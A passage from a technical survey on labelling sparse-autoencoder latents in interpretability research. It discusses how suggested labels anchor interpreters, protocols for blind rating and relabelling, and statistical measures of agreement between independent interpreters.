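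These tasks differ from labelling a latent in ways that could make anchoring stronger or weaker. The crowdworkers chose from a fixed list and often had no way to establish a right answer. An interpreter can type in a sentence and see whether the latent fires, which should make a bad suggestion easier to reject. But an interpreter also has to come up with the alternatives, and may keep the suggested label if they can't think of one.

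### What suggestions are good for

Suggested labels can make people more accurate when most of the suggestions are right. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found higher accuracy, and closer agreement between annotators, in the groups that received suggested labels. Each post had a reference answer from a small set of categories, so accuracy was better defined than it is for a latent's label. The closer agreement is weaker evidence of a benefit, since people who see the same suggestion may agree just because they all followed it. The same applies to agreement between two interpreters who have read the same label on Neuronpedia.

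The evidence on speed is mixed. The policy experts averaged 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, excluding one of the four experts, whose timing was spoiled by interruptions. The crowdworkers were no faster with suggestions, but those who had them also spent time rating how helpful the suggestions were. Suggestions may still make the work less tiring. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators of posts about vaccination reported over 60 percent less exhaustion when they had a language model's labels and explanations.

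For latents, the best argument for working from a suggested label is probably that it can supply an idea the interpreter would have missed. One researcher in the *DECODE* study couldn't find any pattern in a latent's examples, so they took "careful examination of records" from the displayed phrases. They then went back to the examples and found several that didn't match. The suggestion was wrong, but it gave the researcher something to test. Annotators seem to value this. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reports that participants still wanted a language model's explanations, even though these sometimes drew people's labels towards the model's own. One participant said the explanations had prompted changes to the rules they were using.

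### When to read the suggestion

An interpreter can read the suggested label first, write their own label before reading it, or compare several rival suggestions. No experiment has compared these approaches for latents, so the choice depends on the evidence above and on reasoning.

Reading the suggested label first is quickest and does little harm when an error would matter little, for example when someone is skimming hundreds of latents to find a few worth studying. If the label will appear in a paper or a monitor, it makes sense to write one's own before reading the suggestion. Kim and colleagues recommend that software enforce this order, although one screen of their own system deliberately displays a machine-written label above the examples as a starting point. Neuronpedia's embeddable pages have a switch for the explanation, so a colleague could prepare pages without labels.

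Writing a label before seeing the suggested one takes time, and people can also become attached to their own guess and may then dismiss a better suggestion. The interpreter should test a text that fits one label but not the other before choosing between them. Even if the two labels match, both may be over-broad for the same reason.

Showing several suggestions at once is useful if they lead the interpreter to different evidence, as "citation numbers" and "say number 8" do. Schroeder and colleagues propose that showing alternatives might reduce the influence of any one suggestion, but they did not test this. The alternatives should come from different methods or examples. Seeing each one in full also helps. The *DECODE* system groups similar phrases but displays every model's whole description below the groups, so an interpreter can see where the descriptions differ and test those points.

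A language model often generates such alternatives before giving a label, but readers rarely see them. On one page, apparently through a fault, Neuronpedia shows the model's working notes in place of the label. The unit, again from a transcoder, fires on "fact", and the examples include "fact-checking", "factories" and a software package called "factoextra". The notes include the phrases "fact-related terms" and "words starting with fact-". Only the second covers "factories", which has nothing to do with facts, and a reader who saw only the first would not know that the unit fires on such a word.

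### An experiment that would measure the effect

An experiment on latents would need suggestions known to be right or wrong. Researchers could begin with latents whose labels have passed tests on firing texts and on hard negatives. For each one, they would find another latent with a similar direction whose label also seems to fit the first latent's top examples, and use that label as the wrong suggestion. Separate readers should confirm that the wrong label is plausible, since participants would easily reject an absurd one.

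Each interpreter would then label every latent once, after seeing either no suggestion, the well-tested label, or the neighbour's label, chosen at random. Thirty interpreters labelling thirty latents each would produce 900 labels, or about 300 for each condition. At five minutes per latent, each interpreter would work for two and a half hours. The instructions should describe the suggestions as database labels of unknown quality, which is what interpreters work with in practice.

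The researchers would measure the precision and recall of every final label on texts that the interpreters had not seen. The most informative texts are those on which the two suggested labels disagree and the latent behaves as the well-tested one predicts. A judge who doesn't know the condition would decide whether each of these texts fits the final label. Let $w$ be the share of them on which the final label makes the same wrong prediction as the neighbour's label. If its average is $w_0$ without a suggestion, $w_G$ with the good one and $w_N$ with the neighbour's, then

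$$\text{benefit} = w_0 - w_G, \qquad \text{harm} = w_N - w_0$$

If everyone adopted the label they were shown, $w_G$ would be 0 and $w_N$ would be 1. If everyone ignored the suggestions, all three averages would be equal. Values in between could come from a few people adopting the wrong label outright or from many adjusting it too little, so the researchers would also need to look at the individual labels. A record of the sentences interpreters typed into the test box would show whether the suggestion had narrowed their search.

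The result would also indicate how reliable a database has to be before its labels help. If a share $q$ of its labels are good and the rest are like the neighbour's, showing them reduces errors on average when

$$q > \frac{\text{harm}}{\text{benefit} + \text{harm}}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that $w_0 = 0.30$, $w_G = 0.15$ and $w_N = 0.60$. The benefit is 0.15 and the harm 0.30, so more than two thirds of the labels would have to be good. The threshold could be different for labels that are wrong in other ways. An over-broad label, such as "landmarks" for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, fits all the strongest examples, so interpreters may find it harder to reject than a neighbour's label. It would therefore be worth adding over-broad labels as a fourth condition.

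## Hiding information from the rater

A suggested label can't anchor interpreters who never see it. Researchers hide information in interpretability studies, but usually to compare different kinds of units fairly, and seldom to check whether a label is right.

In blind rating, a person judges how interpretable a unit is without knowing, for example, whether it is a latent or a neuron. This makes it harder for researchers to favour their own method. In blind relabelling, a person writes a new label for a latent without seeing the existing one, which can show that other labels also fit the examples.

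A high blind rating is weak evidence that a label is right. The examples for the invented subway latent have an obvious theme, so a blind rater would give it a high score even while labelling it "public transport", which is too broad. The odd-one-out test of Paulo and Belrose requires no label, so it completely separates whether the examples share a theme from whether a label is right. A rater could be right about a latent in this test even if every label for it were wrong.

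### One rater and 162 units

The best-known blind rating is in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken and colleagues wanted to know whether a typical latent is easier to interpret than a typical neuron, and they trusted no measure more than human judgement. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a random set of latents and neurons blind. A "typical" latent here means one from 89 percent of the 4,096 latents, because the team had already excluded 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million.

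To avoid relying on top examples alone, the team divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of each unit from the whole range, then scored intervals separately against it. He scored 412 intervals across the 162 units, or about 2.5 per unit.

He used a six-step rubric that he had helped write. Promoted tokens are the output tokens that the unit makes more likely.

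| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Form an interpretation from the promoted tokens and the examples in all intervals | none |
| Rate confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Rate how well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| Rate how well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, check whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0 or 1 |
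| Rate how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens can't earn the extra point in the next step. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. The team considered scores above 8 "quite interpretable", though they called this threshold very subjective. The interpretations fit intervals with stronger activations better than those with weaker activations.

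The neurons' score is surprising because Bolukbasi and colleagues' readers, who were also blinded, found patterns in most neurons' top sentences. The two studies used different networks and displayed examples differently. A neuron whose top ten examples share a theme may look incoherent when weaker examples appear beside them, so the sampling may well have mattered more than the blinding.

The rubric barely penalises an over-broad label. A rater who labels the subway latent "public transport" could be fully confident and find that every firing token and promoted token fits, which earns 11 points. In the last step, the rater scores how specific the interpretation is, not whether it is as specific as the latent. "Public transport" might get 2 out of 3, for a total of 13, while "subway delays" would get 14.

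The points for promoted tokens matter more when the trained network is compared with a copy whose weights were randomly shuffled. Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on this copy, and many of its latents fired on a single token, as Heap and colleagues found with randomised networks. The latents from the shuffled network had a higher median score in the automated test, but those from the trained network did better in the human ratings. Bricken and colleagues attribute the human result partly to the rubric. Shuffled weights make the promoted tokens meaningless, so a latent from that network can score at most 11, however clear its examples are.

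An early reader of the paper found the account of the procedure vague and wondered how useful the interpretations were in absolute terms. The scores don't measure this, because a confident interpretation that fits the examples may still predict poorly on new text. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since a rater could guess from a page of unrelated examples that the unit was a neuron, and might then give up on it sooner. This is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale, but it could have widened the gap.

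### Comparing one autoencoder with another

Later studies used more raters and simpler scales, mostly to compare autoencoder designs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people rated 150 latents from Pythia 2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma 7B. Half of the latents came from a standard autoencoder and half from the new "gated" design. Raters saw them in random order, without knowing which autoencoder, layer or part of the network each came from. The exception was Gemma's attention latents, which were rated separately because of a debugging problem, so raters knew which part of the network those came from. Raters wrote down an explanation if one fit the latent, especially its strongest examples, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was interpretable. The paper concluded that the two designs were similarly interpretable.

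*Jumping Ahead* (2024) used the same three answers to compare gated autoencoders with two other designs, JumpReLU and TopK. Five raters saw examples from the full range of activations and judged whether each latent was mostly "monosemantic" (having a single meaning). They rated the three designs about equally.

Studies of this size can miss moderate differences. The Pythia part of the gated study had 75 latents from each design. If about 60 percent of each group got a "Yes" (an invented figure), the difference between the two percentages would have a margin of error of roughly 16 points, or somewhat less if pairing the latents reduced the noise. So "similarly interpretable" means no large difference appeared.

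Raters in both studies gave a verdict and wrote an explanation, so they were labelling features without seeing an existing label. But a "Yes" shows only that the rater had an explanation. Checking whether it was right would require testing it on new texts.

Marks and colleagues had people rate neurons and latents from Pythia 70M on a scale from 0 to 100. They call the raters crowdworkers, but the raters were machine learning researchers from the Slack channel of ARENA, a group interested in AI alignment and safety. Each page showed the tokens on which the unit fired most strongly, the output tokens most affected by switching the unit off, and several texts with the firing shaded in blue. It is unclear from the account of the study whether the page concealed which units were neurons and which were latents.

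| Unit | Chosen at random | Most influential on verb agreement | Most influential on the profession classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| Latents | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

Latents scored higher than neurons in every column, and influential latents scored higher than random ones. But the gap between the last two columns may partly reflect the raters' tendency to overlook grammar, since the latents for verb agreement are largely grammatical, while those for the classifier concern things like gender and nursing. A rater who misses the grammatical pattern would probably give the latent a low score, or a high one for the wrong reason.

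Some recent studies hide more information from the rater, but people do less of the rating. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated the coherence of 75 latents, 25 from each of three autoencoders. Each latent's page showed its fifteen top examples and a code from F01 to F75, with nothing to indicate which autoencoder it came from or how often it fired. The researchers also matched the three groups on firing rate, so that rare latents from one autoencoder weren't compared with common ones from another. The most heavily compressed autoencoder scored lower than the standard one, while a moderately compressed version was statistically indistinguishable from the standard one.

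*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which concerns images instead of text, includes a blinded pilot with human raters. Four people and two language models rated sets of four generated images for each of 100 latents, without knowing which of three methods had generated them. All the raters gave one method, EnergyDPS, the highest scores, and their descriptions of its images were also the most similar. The latents were the same for every method, so the differences came from how the researchers displayed them. A latent may therefore get a low blind rating only because of how it was displayed.

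Other studies use human raters mainly to check whether a language model can replace them. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated a language model's work on 30 latents. Each made 450 predictions about activations, and their answers matched the model's 97.3 percent of the time.

### Blind labels for a single latent

No published study appears to have had people relabel latents blind and compared their labels with the existing ones. The closest is an experiment with language models in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), on one latent in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had labelled this latent "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples included answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions".

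They doubted the label after steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations as it writes. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. If the latent represented disclaimers, adding its direction should have kept them at least as common, but they fell to 34.4 percent at one strength and to zero at twice that strength. At the lower strength, the model began to write in a contemplative voice about the nature of thought.

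Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then gave sets of texts to separate instances of Claude Opus 4.7, without revealing where the texts came from, and asked each for a description of 5 to 15 words. Two instances saw the four texts with the strongest firing, and both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth. Two others saw twelve texts written under steering, and both gave the identical description of philosophical contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic".

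Neither of the two instances that read the strongest examples came up with "AI self-disclaimer", although half of those examples opened with a disclaimer. A third instance, which read four other unsteered answers, didn't either. So the original label was only one plausible reading of the evidence. The experiment doesn't show which label better predicts when the latent fires. To find out, an interpreter could start by testing it on a person's diary entry, which fits only "introspective reflection", and a chatbot's statement that it can't give legal advice, which fits only "AI self-disclaimer".

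The difference between the labels for steered and unsteered text is harder to interpret. The strongest examples were all answers to introspective questions, while the steered texts also included a soup recipe, an explanation of car engines and instructions for changing a tyre. Only a labeller who had seen contemplative recipes could have written that the contemplation applied to any topic, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge. Both labels could also be accurate, because a label based on steered text describes what the latent's direction makes the model write, whereas precision and recall concern the texts on which the latent fires.

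The blinding may also have failed because steered text can be recognisable even when the name of the condition is hidden. At the strength used for relabelling, only 12 of 96 answers to the identity questions were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. In a related check, blind labellers compared steered and unsteered texts for ten latents, and in eight cases they described the steered set as looping or repetitive without being asked about it.

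The result covers one latent and a handful of labels, all from the same language model, so the matching answers are weak evidence that the labels are right. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the result qualitative and say a quantitative claim would need more latents and more steering levels.

### What blinding cannot remove

Blinding doesn't correct a misleading choice of examples, because blinded raters see the same examples as everyone else. The post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to displays that sample from evenly spaced intervals of activation, and suggests using deciles (ten groups with equal numbers of firings) instead. Suppose a latent fires 1,100 times, with 1,000 firings in the weakest of 11 equal intervals and 10 in each of the others. If a page shows five examples per interval, only 9 percent of its examples come from the weakest interval, which contains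 91 percent of the firings. If the page uses deciles, nine of the ten groups come entirely from that interval. Two blinded raters could reach opposite verdicts on this latent if one saw evenly spaced examples, which mostly show strong firings, and the other saw deciles, which mostly show ordinary ones.

Raters may also share a belief about what a latent should be like. The forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that ranking latents by how well people can explain their activations assumes that each latent has a single meaning. Its example is a latent that acts as a counter in one of the network's internal procedures, like a loop counter in a computer program. The texts it fires on might have nothing obvious in common, so blind raters would probably call it uninterpretable even though it has a definite function.

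The idea of a single meaning is ambiguous. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five criteria that researchers use for it. A unit may fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or resist division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another, like the 82 latents that Tian and colleagues found, which fire on coherent texts but don't reliably detect the concept. A rater asked whether such a latent is "mostly monosemantic" could reasonably answer either way, and blinding wouldn't reveal that two raters had applied different criteria.

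A blind rater may still want to find a pattern, since that is the task. Blinding didn't stop the readers in the BERT study from finding patterns in random sentences. Raters can also miss real patterns. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of its authors examined 30 random latents from each autoencoder and set a fairly high bar for calling one interpretable. They still expected that they had been overconfident about some latents and had missed abstract patterns in others.

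### A protocol for blind relabelling

The protocol below combines precautions from these studies with some that follow from their weaknesses. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

One person, the preparer, should make the pages, and another should label them. The preparer draws the latents at random from the group before looking at any of them, because picking those with doubtful labels would make the group look worse than it is. The preparer then uses a script to build the pages and store the key that links each page to its latent. An interpreter who works alone can have the script do all of this, but should relabel only latents that somebody else labelled, since a memorable example could remind the interpreter of the old label.

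The script removes the existing label, its scores and any notes. It also replaces the latent's index with a code, because an interpreter could look the index up on Neuronpedia. If the study compares kinds of unit, the script should also remove the layer, dictionary and firing rate. The groups in such a study should have similar firing rates, as in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. Every page should have the same number of excerpts, all of the same length, with activations shown as a share of the unit's maximum. The excerpts should include weak firings and come from more than one corpus, and the page should show what share of all firings each level of strength represents.

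The preparer also mixes in control pages without marking them.

| Control page | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random texts with false highlights | How often the interpreter finds a pattern in texts chosen by chance |
| Latents whose labels have passed tests with hard negatives | How often a blind interpreter arrives at a label known to be good |
| Latents the interpreter has already labelled, with new examples | How much a label depends on the choice of examples |
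| Latents from a network with shuffled weights | How often the text alone produces a clear theme |

The last kind is necessary only if the study makes claims about what the network has learned. Random texts have no latent behind them, so they have no promoted tokens. Because this would reveal which pages are random, either every page should omit promoted tokens or the random pages should show tokens taken from another unit. The test box would also reveal the random pages, so interpreters should get it only in a second round, after they have recorded a first label.

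Interpreting a mismatch requires the latents with well-tested labels. Suppose, using invented figures, that blind interpreters write something different from a good label 30 percent of the time and from a bad label 90 percent of the time. A mismatch then raises the odds that the old label is bad by a factor of only 3. If interpreters wrote something different from a good label 80 percent of the time, the factor would be about 1.1, and a mismatch would be very weak evidence against the old label. The experiment on the disclaimer latent had no such comparison, so it is hard to know how much weight the new labels deserve.

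Before the preparer opens the key, interpreters write down a label for each page or "no pattern", which should be an equally acceptable answer. They also record their confidence, a rival label, and any latent they think they recognise. In a study that compares kinds of unit, they guess which kind each page shows and give a reason. The blinding failed if they guessed correctly from the layout of the page. Guessing correctly from the clarity of the theme is not a problem, since clarity may be a real difference between the kinds.

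The team should also agree in advance on when two labels count as the same and how to choose between labels that differ. The fairest way to choose is again to test texts that fit one label but not the other. The person who decides which texts fit should see the two labels in random order, without knowing which is the original. The blind label may be the worse of the two, so it should replace the original only if it better predicts when the latent fires.

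## Comparing independent interpreters of the same latent

Two people who label the same latent separately will often write different labels. One of them may have read the examples carelessly. The latent may have no clear theme, so each person settled on whatever came to mind, or it may fire on several unrelated things and each person noticed a different one. They may also have had the same idea and worded it differently. A careless label should be discarded, labels that each describe part of a mixed latent should both be kept, and two phrasings of one idea need no action. It is hard to tell from the wording of the labels which of these has happened.

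### Three descriptions of each neuron

One large set of independent descriptions covers ordinary neurons in vision networks. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues paid crowdworkers to describe about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three people for each neuron. Each person saw the fifteen images that activated the neuron most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and described what those regions showed in one sentence.

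Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which scores how similar two texts are. It uses a language model to represent each word in context as a list of numbers, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. Identical sentences score 1. The values in the table are low enough to suggest that they used the rescaled version, in which unrelated sentences score about 0. The last column compares the human descriptions with those of a program trained on other neurons from the same dataset.

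| Network | Training images | Person against person | Program against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Hernandez and colleagues note that neurons in some networks have clearer examples than those in others, which may explain part of the variation between rows. Haste probably lowers all the scores. In early trials, people took about 30 seconds to look at fifteen images and write a sentence, and were paid eight cents for it.

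The program's descriptions match people's descriptions better than people's match each other's, perhaps because the program learned to write typical descriptions. Across the tests on unfamiliar neurons, its descriptions averaged 2.7 words and drew on about 1,000 different words, while people's averaged 4.5 words and drew on about 4,600. A typical phrase tends to be closer to each person's phrase than two people's phrases are to each other, much as an average is closer to most measurements than they are to one another. The two scores may also have been averaged over the three human descriptions in different ways. Either way, the higher score is not evidence that the program interpreted the neurons better.

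A measure of wording can miss agreement between interpreters. In an example from Hernandez and colleagues, three people described one neuron as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". These descriptions share almost no words, but chains, poles and snakes are all long and thin, so the three people may have noticed the same thing and described it at different breadths. Testing whether the neuron responds to a picture of a pencil would help to settle this, because a pencil fits only "long, thin objects".

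Labels that look alike can also lead to different predictions. For another neuron, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the program wrote "diagonal lines", but no line fits both. Two people who labeled the same neuron wrote "a peacock" and "peacock tail feathers", which lead to different predictions for a peacock's head.

### Letting the labels predict

Comparing what the labels predict is more informative. Suppose one interpreter labels a latent A and another labels it B. A judge who has not seen the latent's examples reads new texts and decides whether each fits A and whether it fits B. The researchers then check where the latent fires.

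Where both labels give the same prediction, they are right or wrong together. Where the predictions differ, exactly one label is right. If the labels differ on $n$ of $N$ texts and the latent behaves as A predicts on $k$ of those, then

$$\text{accuracy of A} - \text{accuracy of B} = \frac{k - (n-k)}{N} = \frac{2k - n}{N}$$

so only the disputed texts affect which label does better. If the labels were equally good, $k$ would behave like the number of heads in $n$ coin tosses. Nine or more heads in ten tosses occur about 1 percent of the time, and eight or more about 5 percent, so even ten disputed texts can be enough to choose a label.

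This count can show which label is better, but not why the interpreters disagreed. To find out why, the researchers need to look separately at the texts that fit only A, only B and both.

| Texts that fit only A | Texts that fit only B | Texts that fit both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any exist | Hardly any exist | Fires or silent | Two phrasings of one idea |
| Fires | Silent | Fires | A is the better label |
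| Fires | Fires | Fires | Several meanings, or one broader idea |
| Silent | Silent | Fires | Both labels are over-broad |
| Fires on some | Fires on some | Fires on some | A vague latent, or two labels that miss the pattern |

The fourth row would apply if a latent fired on plural nouns in political articles and one interpreter labelled it "politics" and the other "plural nouns". Each label is too broad, and combining them gives a better one. If one label is a narrower version of the other, as "subway delays" is of "public transport", no text fits only the narrower label, so testing the latent on texts that fit only the broader one shows which label is better.

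When the latent fires on texts that fit either interpreter's label, the interpreters can test a text that fits neither label but does fit a broader idea covering both. If the latent fires on that text too, the broader label is probably right. If it doesn't, the latent may have two meanings, and both labels should stay.

When one interpreter's label does worse than another's, researchers can check it against the examples its writer saw. If the label doesn't fit the examples, the writer probably misread them. If it fits them all, the examples supported a wrong guess that a more careful reader might also have made.

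It also matters who makes the predictions, because an interpreter who applies their own label may draw on things they noticed but never wrote down. If two interpreters make similar predictions but a judge working from their written labels finds many differences, the interpreters had the same idea and at least one of them expressed it badly.

Most texts drawn at random from a corpus fit neither label, so the test needs texts that fit one label but not the other. A language model can write these. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested single labels with model-written prompts, some that fit the label and some just outside it. With two labels, the language model should write both kinds of prompt for each, since prompts written from only one label would probably include few texts that only the other covers.

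### What three annotators matched

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, used a procedure close to this one to compare three annotators with a language model on 30 latents from Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, each annotator read examples, wrote a label of up to 30 words, and used it to predict which of fifteen new texts would make the latent fire. GPT-5-mini made predictions from a machine-written label.

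| Annotator | Predictions that matched the model's | Mismatches out of 450 | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | about 10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | about 15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | about 11 | 0.86 |

The match rates look almost perfect and the correlations much weaker, but they measure different things. The match rate counts individual yes-or-no predictions, while the correlation compares scores, each of which is the share of predictions that were right.

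These scores probably varied little. In the main experiments, latents from the two kinds of autoencoder averaged about 0.92, which is a little over one error per fifteen texts. If most latents have between zero and two errors, a single mismatch can move a latent from one end of the range to the middle.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the human and machine scores have the same average and the same spread, and that no latent has more than one mismatch. Each mismatch then changes one latent's score by exactly one text, and the correlation across the 30 latents is

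$$r = 1 - \frac{m}{2 \times 30 \times s^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of mismatches and $s$ is the standard deviation of the number of errors per latent. With $s = 1$, the three annotators would have correlations of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.82. With $s = 3$, the same mismatches would give 0.97 or 0.98. So a handful of mismatches among scores that barely vary could produce most of the gap. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Jin and colleagues do not report the spread of the scores for these latents.

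They also do not report how often the annotators agreed with one another, but the annotators' mismatches with the model limit how often they could have disagreed. If all three judged the same texts, two annotators who differed from the model 15 and 11 times cannot have differed from each other more than 26 times. Every pair of annotators therefore agreed on at least 94 percent of predictions, which is encouraging for labels that three people wrote independently.

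The texts may have made agreement easy, though. Jin and colleagues print one set of fifteen, for a latent with the machine-written label "words describing round or circular shapes". Nine of the texts contain no such word, so almost any sensible label would give the same prediction for them. Only one text clearly separates this label from a rival such as 'the words "round" and "circular"'. It is about the eleventh round of a competition, where "round" does not describe a shape. Two people using these labels would agree on fourteen of the fifteen texts, or 93 percent, without having settled whether the latent responds to shapes or to words.

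In one of this latent's examples, a text about "circular and spherical objects", the latent fired on "circular", but the display does not mark "spherical". Testing the latent on a few more texts with "spherical", "globe" or "a round of applause" would help more in choosing between the two labels than looking at another hundred random texts.

### Agreement beyond chance

A percentage of agreement includes the agreement that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, the measure Choi and colleagues used for their policy experts, corrects for this:

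$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k\, q_k$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if they chose independently, with one person using category $k$ for a share $p_k$ of the cases and the other for a share $q_k$.

Liu and colleagues used kappa to measure how far two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders agreed when rating an AI agent's proposals for 40 latents. Each proposal described the texts on which a latent fires, the output tokens that become more likely when the latent is amplified, and the connection between the two. The researchers did not see the agent's scores or each other's answers. Because they did not write labels themselves, the result shows only how far they agreed about the descriptions they were given.

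The researchers rated how plausible the connection was on a five-point scale and reached a weighted kappa of 0.841. The weights grow with the square of the gap between two ratings, so a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point difference. Liu and colleagues had also picked latents with low, middling and high scores from the system, which makes a high kappa easier to reach than with latents that are all about equally plausible.

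The researchers also sorted each connection into one of three categories, and here they agreed less.

| Category | Makes the latent fire | Becomes more likely in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Shift: different but connected concepts | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| Break: no established connection | "progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" |

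They agreed on 70 percent of the latents, or 28 of 40, with a kappa of 0.576. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.70 - 0.576}{1 - 0.576} \approx 0.29$$

This chance agreement is surprisingly low. If two people use three categories in the same proportions, their chance agreement is at least one third, because the squares of three shares that add up to 1 total at least $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The two researchers must therefore have used the categories in different proportions.

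The figures reveal more than that. Suppose that one researcher used the three categories 20, 7 and 13 times, and the other 8, 18 and 14 times. Then

$$p_e = \frac{20 \times 8 + 7 \times 18 + 13 \times 14}{40^2} = \frac{468}{1{,}600} \approx 0.29$$

and 28 agreements give a kappa of 0.576, as published. With these counts, 28 is also the most agreements possible ($8 + 7 + 13$). Other counts fit the published figures too, but all of them have the same structure. One researcher chose the same category in all twelve disputed cases, and in eleven of those the other researcher chose the same alternative.

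Carelessness or vague latents would probably have produced more scattered disagreements. This pattern suggests that the researchers drew the line between two categories in different places, perhaps because one researcher required more evidence for a connection. If so, a clearer definition would help more than more careful reading. The published figures don't show which two categories were involved, so it would help if such studies reported the full table of counts alongside kappa.

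Interpreters might also disagree because one describes what makes a latent fire and another describes what it promotes in the output. Liu and colleagues examined 215 latents for which both kinds of description had passed automated tests, and classified the two descriptions as equivalent for only 29 percent. One latent fires on "alone" and promotes words such as "horrible" and "cruel". An interpreter who looked at the firing texts might label it "being alone", while another who looked at the promoted tokens might write "harsh judgements", and both would be right about what they had described. The exact share is uncertain because a language model helped with the classification and the two researchers had trouble agreeing on the same categories. But interpreters who plan to compare labels should decide in advance whether to describe the firing or the output.

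### Sorting latents into kinds

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied how language models relate to brain activity in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*. They used GPT-4 to sort latents into five categories: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction (for latents that track how uncertain the model is about the next word) and other. To check the result, two graduate students in computational linguistics independently sorted 500 latents. The paper reports 14 percent disagreement and a kappa of 0.81.

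It is unclear whose disagreement the 14 percent figure measures. One appendix seems to apply it to the two students, while another describes it as disagreement between people and GPT-4. A table comparing GPT-4's categories with the human ones for one layer of GPT-2 XL gives a higher figure.

| GPT-4's category | Latents that people put in the same category |
|---|---|
| Semantic | 82% |
| Syntactic | 86% |
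| Lexical | 84% |
| Prediction | 79% |
| Other | 62% |

The sample had 100 latents from each of GPT-4's five categories, so overall agreement is the average of the category rates, 78.6 percent, and disagreement is about 21 percent. Because each of GPT-4's categories holds one fifth of the sample, chance agreement is 20 percent however people sorted the latents. Kappa is then $(0.786 - 0.2)/0.8 \approx 0.73$, lower than the published 0.81. Disagreement of 14 percent, with similar chance agreement, would give a kappa of about 0.83. The published figures of 14 percent disagreement and 0.81 kappa may therefore be for the two students, with people and GPT-4 agreeing somewhat less.

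Agreement was lowest for "other", the category for latents with no consistent pattern. People put 38 percent of these latents into another category. This fits the idea that people disagree most when a latent is vague, since some will find a theme that others don't see.

Two latents that Guo and colleagues describe show that people who disagree about a latent's category may or may not disagree about its label. One, which they call ambiguous, fires on "old", "ancient", "ran", "dark" and "cold", and two people might well label it differently. The other, which they call borderline between semantic and prediction, fires on "never", "suddenly", "rarely", "surprisingly" and "unexpectedly". Two people could both label it "adverbs about unexpected or rare events" and still put it in different categories. People could also agree that a latent is semantic while one thinks it is about subways and the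 other thinks it is about buses.

### How interpreters can agree and be wrong

Interpreters who read the same top examples can make the same mistake. If two of them label the invented subway latent "public transport" and "mass transit", the labels will give nearly the same predictions on any set of texts, and both will be far too broad. Similarly, both of Bolukbasi and colleagues' readers found patterns for most of the random directions.

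High agreement can therefore coexist with mediocre accuracy. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the examples for 20 percent of latents suggest the same wrong label to everyone, and that on the other 80 percent each interpreter independently has a 95 percent chance of being right. Two interpreters agree on at least

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95^2 \approx 92\%$$

of the latents, but each is right on only $0.8 \times 0.95 = 76$ percent. A third interpreter with the same examples would make the agreement look better established without correcting any of the shared mistakes.

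Using a language model as the second interpreter does not remove the problem. Guo and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus re-sort 200 of the latents that GPT-4 had sorted, and the two sets of categories matched with a kappa of 0.84. The researchers acknowledge that such checks show whether the sorting can be reproduced but cannot rule out a blind spot the models share.

Giving each interpreter examples from a different corpus helps catch labels based on patterns found in only one corpus. It does little to catch an over-broad label such as "public transport", because that label fits any sample of the texts on which the subway latent fires. Even when two interpreters agree completely, it is worth testing the latent on a few new texts that fit their label before accepting it.

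### A shortage of independent labels

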